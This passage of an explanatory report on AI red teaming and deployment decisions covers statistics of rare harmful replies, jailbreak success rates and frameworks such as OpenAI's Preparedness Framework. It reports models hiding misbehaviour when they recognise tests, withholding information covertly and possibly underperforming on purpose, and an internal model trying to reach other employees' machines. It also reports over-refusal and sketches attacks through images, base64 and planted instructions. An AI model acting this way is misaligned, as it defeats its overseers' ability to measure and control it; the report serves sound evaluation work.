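−log Q(n) ≈ c × n<sup>−k</sup>

The team fits c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and then calculates Q(n) for a much larger number of queries.

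Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−4</sup>. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability | Source |
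|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

No query in the test would be likely to get a harmful reply, but among 100,000 queries the developer should expect one that gets a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Measuring such small probabilities directly would take too many samples, so in most experiments they calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful text.

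The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when the team used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

Some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. A developer could use the method as an early warning, but not to set a precise limit.

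In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled full replies and checked them for a key word. The forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 per cent of cases. Forecasts of how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down were also fairly accurate. However, these came from multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

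The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. This assumption fails if an attacker studies the model and invents a new technique, and estimates of how much a fuzzer has yet to find fail for the same reason. The team also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling with deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate the risk of rare harmful replies.

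### What a clean result is worth

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a developer may want to know how much a null result should change its opinion of a model. Kaur's analysis, a single-author preprint from July 2026, answers this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model is unsafe)/P(result if the model is acceptable)

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

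In her main example, an unsafe model gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model does so for 1 in 2,000. An unsafe model is therefore (0.999/0.9995)<sup>520</sup>, or 0.77, times as likely as an acceptable one to pass all 520 prompts. If the model passes, a developer who had thought it equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should now put the probability that it is unsafe at 0.77/1.77, or about 44 per cent instead of 50. The same result is much stronger evidence against more common failures.

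| Unsafe and acceptable failure rates | Probability that the model is unsafe after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 46,049 |

An existing test set can provide good evidence about failures that occur once in 100 prompts. But if the failure rate that would make a model unsafe is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the acceptable rate is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a failure won't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur argues that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger test sets.

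Her calculation also shows that when failures are common, a single failure can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If an unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of prompts, it should produce about five failures in 520, while an acceptable one should produce between two and three. Exactly one failure is therefore more likely with an acceptable model. It still proves that the model can produce the harmful reply, and no number of refusals could disprove that.

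### Two red teams with the same success rate

Skilled attackers can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but only if their results differ between safe and unsafe models. Kaur compares two hypothetical procedures that both break 90 per cent of unsafe models. The first breaks 10 per cent of safe models, while the second breaks 85 per cent, perhaps because its judge counts harmless replies as harmful.

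| | First procedure | Second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding nothing if the model is unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of finding nothing if the model is acceptable | 90% | 15% |
| Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Probability that the model is unsafe afterwards, if it was 50% before | 10% | 40% |

A developer that knew only the 90 per cent success rate would value both procedures equally. If five independent campaigns with the second procedure found nothing, the combined ratio would be 0.67<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than a single campaign with the first procedure that found nothing. At the rates used earlier, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that single campaign.

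The same reasoning applies when the attackers succeed. Success with the first procedure raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 90 per cent, but success with the second raises it only to 51 per cent. The developer still has a specific failure to examine and fix.

These calculations assume approximately independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial, not 100. To repeat the trial, someone has to start again without using what the first expert learned. Counting each message as a trial would make a null result look much stronger than it is.

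The success rates in the example are invented, and measuring real ones is difficult. Kaur suggests first running the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, but she says they almost never report how often their red teams succeed against these models. Even that rate would be misleading if the model under test recognized the test and behaved differently. Measuring how often the procedure breaks acceptable models is harder still, because someone first has to establish that those models are acceptable.

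### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers and researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that these comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the prompts and the judge measure those quantities accurately.

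Rates based on different numbers of attempts often fail to meet the first condition. Suppose one attack always works on 40 of 100 harmful requests and never on the other 60, while another has a 5 per cent chance of working on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, the first attack succeeds on 40 per cent of requests and the second on 5 per cent. With 50 attempts per request, the first still succeeds on 40 per cent, but the second succeeds on 92 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). The one-attempt figure matters more if the developer bans attackers quickly, and the 50-attempt figure matters more if attackers can keep trying.

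A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 reported a success rate of 89 per cent for one and 31 per cent for the other, greedy coordinate gradient. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the original researchers had chosen the best of 392 replies for the first attack but used a single reply for the second. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

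Chouldechova's team also reexamined a study of 17 jailbreak methods, which gave each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once. On a small version of Llama 2, the unmodified requests had succeeded 31 per cent of the time. When the team sent each one 50 times, with the model set to give more varied replies, the figure rose to 83 per cent. In the original study, most of the jailbreaks had scored below 60 per cent and the best about 88 per cent. The team used a different judge, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage came from having more attempts.

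*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) includes the number of attempts in the measure's name. ASR@1 is the attack success rate with one attempt, and ASR@50 is the rate with 50. This makes it easier to notice when someone compares rates based on different numbers of attempts.

Even with equal numbers of attempts, a judge's errors can make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. But it misses more harmful replies from one model and wrongly flags more harmless replies from the other, so the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. Researchers therefore need to check both kinds of error separately for each model.

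Poorly chosen prompts can also make a result misleading. The study of 17 jailbreaks included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova's team judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. The team considered seven borderline and two harmless, so a high success rate on these requests is weak evidence about safety.

Small samples add uncertainty. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares eight methods on the same 50 requests for each model and does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Detecting small changes in rare failures takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of a model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a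 drop in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The largest of the eight test sets she examined has 2,100 prompts.

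## Why AI red teams miss failures or misjudge them

A red team can run thousands of tests and still overlook a common failure because none of its members thought to look for it. More tests of the same kind only reduce uncertainty about the failures the team did look for. A red team can also overstate the danger of a harmful reply that gives an attacker almost nothing new.

### Testers search where their experience leads them

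Suppose a chatbot helps fraudsters with a particular pension scam, and each fraud investigator who tests it has a 20 per cent chance of noticing. Ten investigators working separately have an 89 per cent chance of finding the problem, while ten machine-learning engineers who have never heard of the scam have almost no chance, however many prompts they send.

Some of the researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) connected their red teaming to earlier work on reinforcement learning or model optimization. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is in English only, and that most employees who red-team for their company know little about law, ethics or other cultures.

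What testers find also depends on their time and instructions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) examined six early exercises, including the tests of GPT-4 and the DEF CON event. Crowds of testers had little time and mostly focused on harms that were easy to produce, so more complex ones may have gone untested. Specialists had more time and explored risks in more detail, but choosing them introduces another bias. Precise instructions make testers cover the known risks, while open instructions let them find unexpected ones but may produce findings that matter little in practice.

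Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a large crowd open instructions and plenty of time, and having specialists judge the results. None of the six exercises did this, and it would be expensive. A cheaper improvement is for the published report to list the important risks that nobody tested.

### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't elicit its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites the observation that models which fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with them. It argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one test set-up unless it specifies how the testers elicited that ability.

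Small improvements in elicitation can make a large difference on long tasks. If an agent must complete ten steps in a row and gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes the task 11 per cent of the time. If a tool for checking its work raises the rate to 95 per cent, the agent finishes 60 per cent of the time. Testers who left out the tool would report that the agent usually fails.

Nobody can prove that they have found the best way to use a model, but testers can try as hard as a likely attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to do so by training the model further, running several agents together and connecting them to useful tools. The reviewers scored this part of the developer's policy at 75 per cent. They wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers would have, and specifics such as how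 much computing power it would use for the extra training. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether testers found nothing because the model is weak or because they didn't try hard enough.

### Differences between the tested and released versions

Even a seemingly minor difference between the tested and released versions can change the result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions on an image. Testing only text input would have led to the wrong conclusion about any product that lets users upload pictures.

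A more capable model can also be open to attacks that didn't work on its predecessor. Larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, so an attacker can hide a request in it. A smaller model may not understand the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues reasonably consider it a waste of effort to try such attacks on small models, but a developer who later switches to a larger model needs to try them then.

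Testing the finished product avoids most of these problems but leaves little time for repairs. Developers can instead test early versions to find weaknesses, then repeat the important attacks on the release version with the safeguards and tools that customers will get.

### Models that recognize a test

European banks hide simulated attacks from their blue teams because people who know about a test behave differently. AI models may also behave differently if they detect a test.

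In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, trained two models to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against covert actions such as withholding information from the user. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. According to Apollo Research, the share of samples in which they did so rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini.

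If both sets of figures cover the same tests, the increase in remarks about being tested is too small to explain most of o3's improvement, but it could explain about half of o4-mini's. The models may also have recognized tests without mentioning it. Removing these remarks from a model's reasoning, or inserting them, changed the rate of covert actions. OpenAI acknowledges that recognition may have affected the results.

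Recognition of tests can also increase without safety training. Apollo compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve its abilities. The early version spoke of being tested in 2 per cent of samples, and the late version in 20.6 per cent. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers says that recognition increased in the covert-action study even though the team had filtered out training examples that showed it. He expects the same to happen at every developer that trains models by reinforcement learning.

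Developers now check a model's internal activity, as well as its words, for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts the model's internal activity suggested it was considering that it might be in a test. The share was lower when counted by individual turns.

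| Signs of test recognition | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Spoken only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and spoken | 0.3% |

Reading only the model's words would miss about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of recognition. The internal method is also incomplete. The model mentioned recognition in 1.1 per cent of all turns, but the method clearly detected it in only about a quarter of those (0.3 per cent of all turns).

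Anthropic believes it understands the model's behaviour reasonably well, partly because it considers the overall rate of test recognition low enough. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it takes a situation as real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 29 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 3.6 per cent, which is fairly close to the true rate. If it recognizes 90 per cent, they will measure only 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if the model isn't especially good at recognizing the tests that matter most.

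Later system cards give more reason for concern. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that Mythos 5's rates of recognizing them are "significant, and not always verbalized". The Opus 4.8 card mentions "concerning hints" of the problem. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, Anthropic believes that verbalized recognition has increased since Opus 4.7, although one of its measurements suggests the opposite.

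Testers can estimate how much a model's behavior depends on recognizing a test by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition and repeating the test. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's results from doing this in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, while other results changed little. It may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic's other explanation is that the model spots misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it might be equally suspicious of a real criminal. The blogger replies that Anthropic could probably check this fairly easily.

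*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models recognizing they are being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This recognition could also distort tests of ability, since a model might deliberately perform badly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

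### Testing the model but not the system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and overlook the software, people and incentives around it. They want red teams to start before anyone has built a model, by asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. The teams would then examine every later stage, including the choice of data and what happens to stored data when the company retires the system. Some failures begin outside the model. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet through flaws in a service for installing software. Testing the agents' replies to harmful requests would not have revealed those flaws.

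Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that model-only tests miss weaknesses, and say that many of their own operations target whole systems. Their red team at Microsoft had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Testing the model alone would have missed most of one attack they describe. The testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

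Microsoft's experience shows that a red team can examine the technical system around a model, but it doesn't address the complaint that many red teams start work after the most important decisions have been made. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their plan would require tools that nobody has built yet and changes to how companies are organized. The plan also assumes that methods from computer security will work for AI, which they say may not be true. A red team that has to question every decision may also have little time to attack the product.

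### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. The six exercises they examined differed widely in aims and methods, and the developers had no standard for what to disclose. Only three exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. All six found problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

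Feffer and colleagues found that red teaming did expose harmful behaviour in all six cases, and that more systematic methods seemed to have missed it. Releasing a model after repairs can be a sensible response to a finding. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

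Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that some scepticism is healthy and say that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. They point out that a red team can explore harms that no benchmark measures yet. That is a good reason to keep red teaming, but not a reason to treat a finished exercise as proof of safety.

### Pressure inside organizations

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Eleven described red teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described it happening just before release. A serious problem found that late can require expensive changes and delay the launch.

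On the fifth day of one test, the red team's boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win. Another team interrupted the sensors of an AI weather forecasting system and generated false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might be useful for social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

Some testers worked mainly from lists of forbidden words. One expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 terms and tried to make a government chatbot produce them. Such a test can miss a dangerous answer that uses only ordinary words. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, since regulators would concentrate on the worst.

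Close contact with developers can also make testers less creative. One participant said that red teamers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws where those colleagues would. Some teams had little power within their organizations. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers.

The participants were mostly young men, and some recruited others they knew, so the study can't show how common these problems are in China or elsewhere. But managers anywhere may dislike a finding that delays a launch. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes cost less. Late tests are still necessary because only they cover the finished product.

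### Harmful replies that add little danger

If a chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the red team usually records a failure. But the same information may be in an encyclopedia, or the instructions may be useless to someone without training. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears. Testers rarely check whether a person could use the content, or how far that person would get with an ordinary web search.

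This mistake causes problems too. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as offensive language. Training models to avoid such harms can make them refuse innocent requests, and in one study a model would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone to cause harm:

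U = performance with the model/performance without it

If 10 per cent of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 15 per cent complete it with the model's help, the ratio U is 1.5. If people can complete it only with the model's help, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. They also recommend having the model do the task alone, to find out whether the person contributes anything.

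Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks, which may not predict the real danger well. They also need many participants, because missing a dangerous increase is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

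*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind in biology, which took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use ordinary websites, and one could also use leading AI models. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

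Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This gives a U of 0.79, but two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher success rate. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

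Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. A fivefold increase is very unlikely, at least for these models and these users.

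The models had done very well on written biology tests, so a red team that relied on such tests could have overestimated how much the models would help a novice. Novices may not know what to ask and may not recognize a wrong answer. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A trained biologist might get much more out of the same models, and newer models may help novices more. The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, so the small effect isn't evidence that safeguards work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

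### Who pays, who publishes and who gets access

A company's own red team knows the product well but may hesitate to recommend blocking a release that the company wants. Outside testers can recommend this more freely, but Feffer and colleagues point out that these testers usually lack the power to enforce their recommendations. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining internal and outside testers and requiring companies to disclose what the testers recommended.

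Outside research often depends on industry money too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorized publication. The funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial, and the team registered its main analysis before learning who was in which group. These precautions make it hard to change the analysis to suit a funder, but a fully independent board would have been better.

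Developers could safely publish what each test cost, which would help outsiders plan their own tests. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend a standard form for reporting flaws, a central body to pass reports to every affected developer, and legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith.

Testers also need access to the model, and governments don't always get it. The UK's AISI could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director wrote that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Similar American organizations had access, so the model still had some outside testing. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models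 from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

AISI relies on voluntary agreements and has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that it regained access after 17 days. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

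## From findings to a decision on deployment

Testers usually don't decide whether a system goes on sale. They give a list of failures to someone else, who has to judge how serious each one is, whether the repair worked, and whether the risk that remains after repairs and safeguards is acceptable.

### From a failure to a retest

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that organizes customers' files. In 3 of 1,000 test tasks, the agent permanently deletes a folder it should only have renamed.

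The team first tries to reproduce the failures, since the test machine or the grading software might have caused them. It restores the same files, instructions and model version, and runs each of the three tasks another 100 times. The agent deletes the folder in about 30% of these runs.

The team then rates the severity of the failure by asking how much harm it does, how many customers it could affect, whether they can undo it, and whether an attacker could trigger it. A rare failure that permanently deletes files ranks well above a misspelled folder name that appears every day.

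Next the team looks for the cause. The logs show that the agent deletes a folder when another one already has the new name, apparently to make room. The team could train the model not to do this, or change the renaming tool so that it can't delete anything. Changing the tool is more dependable because it works whatever the model does.

The same deletion would need a different fix if a planted instruction had caused it. Three US agencies drew this distinction in October 2026, in voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that nobody told the agent to take and that break its operator's rules or controls. They treat an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed. They also define near misses, so that testers record events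 that could easily have become incidents.

After the repair, the team repeats the original tasks. If the repair had no effect, the agent would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing 20 repeats of one task without a deletion (0.7<sup>20</sup> is about 0.0008). A short retest can therefore show that the known cases work. The team also has to vary the folder names and instructions to check that the repair covers more than those cases, and rerun ordinary tasks to check that it didn't break anything else.

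OpenAI says it ran a retest of this kind before letting staff use an internal model again. It replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, connected to other machines without good reason, and tried but failed to access some that belonged to other employees. Another reviewer might have rated this case as more severe, since the attempt did no damage only because it failed.

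### What 1,000 clean retests show

Suppose the team also runs 1,000 new tasks like those in the first test, and the agent wrongly deletes nothing. If the agent still failed 3 times in 1,000 on average, a test with no failures would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.997<sup>1,000</sup>). This is weaker evidence that the repair worked than it seems, because the old rate is only an estimate from three failures. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000 all along, the first test had about an 8 per cent chance of producing three or more failures, and the second had a 37 per cent chance of producing none.

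The team can compare the two tests without assuming a failure rate. If the repair did nothing, each of the three failures was equally likely to turn up in either batch of 1,000 tasks. The chance that all three would turn up in the first batch is then ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent. The counts alone are therefore weaker evidence for the repair than the 5 per cent figure suggests, though the team has better reason to trust the repair if it understands what caused the failures.

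If customers use the agent a million times a day, it would lose 3,000 folders a day at the old rate. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean retests put the upper limit on the new rate at about 3 in 1,000, so the agent could still lose nearly as many folders as before. To bring the limit down to ten folders a day, the team would need about 300,000 clean retests.

### A second safeguard or a smaller release

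The developer could instead keep every deleted folder for 30 days so that customers can restore it. Deletions would be just as common but much less harmful, even if the repair had failed.

Customers can't undo some mistakes, such as the agent sending private files to a stranger, so a safeguard has to stop them before they happen. A monitor that blocks 90 per cent of such mistakes would cut 3,000 a day to 300. A second monitor that also blocks 90 per cent would cut them to 30 if the two made independent errors. If both rely on the same AI model, they may miss the same cases, and the number could stay close to 300.

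A limited release reduces the harm and provides a larger test. With 10,000 uses a day, the old failure rate would cause about 30 lost folders a day. One day without a lost folder would almost rule out the old rate and put the upper limit on the new rate at about 3 in 10,000. This inference holds only if the developer would notice a lost folder and if the first customers use the agent much as later ones will. A company that invites only experienced programmers may learn little about how the agent handles other users' files.

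### How other industries turn results into decisions

Banks, plant operators and AI developers connect test results to decisions in quite different ways.

| Type of rule | Example | Consequence of a bad result | Who can use judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic requirement | A bank's stress capital buffer | The bank must hold more capital | Supervisors, when they choose the scenario and models |
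| Repair plan and attestation | A simulated attack on a bank | The bank must plan repairs, but can still get the attestation | The bank and the authority overseeing the test |
| Certified safety level | A safety controller's SIL | The plant can't rely on the controller where it needs a higher level | Engineers who assess the evidence |
| Developer's own threshold | An AI company's safety framework | The company adds safeguards or delays the release | The company |

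An automatic requirement is hard to relax after a bad result, but it can't be better than the model it is based on. A repair plan suits a payment system that is already running and that nobody can switch off for a year, while a certified level suits equipment with measurable failure rates.

An automatic rule, such as no release if attacks succeed more than 1 per cent of the time, would give AI developers a reason to choose weak attackers or lenient judges, and success rates would not be comparable between companies. A company that sets its own threshold can respond to a danger before anyone has agreed how to measure it, but it also decides for itself whether a profitable product is too dangerous to sell.

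### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

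Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that it may have reached a capability threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software it has, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, receives the results and can ask for slower checks such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

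If the group decides that the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, propose further safeguards, or propose a more restricted release. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt development of a model at Critical until it has specified what a Critical standard requires.

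OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The company can also lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

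This exception makes some sense, because withholding a model protects people less when criminals can already use another one. But if the rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own safeguards and they would still be stronger. A second poorly protected model would also help criminals if it could do things the first could not.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, welcomes the clearer structure of the 2025 version but objects that it barely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The company has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which one executive might take to mean 99 per cent confidence and another 80 per cent. SIL ratings for industrial controllers, by contrast, set numerical limits on failures.

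### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally tied a model's abilities to increasingly strict protections called AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of protection because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports, one on abilities and one on safeguards, parallel Anthropic's.

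Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It also drops the company's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and makes no commitment to pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Both companies allow competition to affect their safety decisions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival's release, and Anthropic may carry on developing because a rival is close behind. A pause by one company does less good if another builds the same thing a month later. But if several companies reason this way, they could all continue even though each would prefer that they all stop.

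### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level in cybersecurity. When OpenAI can't rule out a dangerous ability, it sometimes acts as if the model has it. This is a sensible precaution, since stronger evidence may arrive only after weeks of tests on a model that is already dangerous.

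*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work with Astra already met new security requirements and continued, but many other tasks had to wait, with safety research due to resume first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing as running it.

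The wording of the halt rule matters because the rule applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and also judges whether its work meets it.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company would give its most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later through a programme for people who defend computer systems. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers two days later.

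The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). Refusals alone would be poor protection for a model this capable, so it is reasonable to restrict who can use its strongest functions.

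Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US government before the release, under a voluntary agreement whose details are not public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to elaborate when asked how the review worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tested or what result would have led it to object.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

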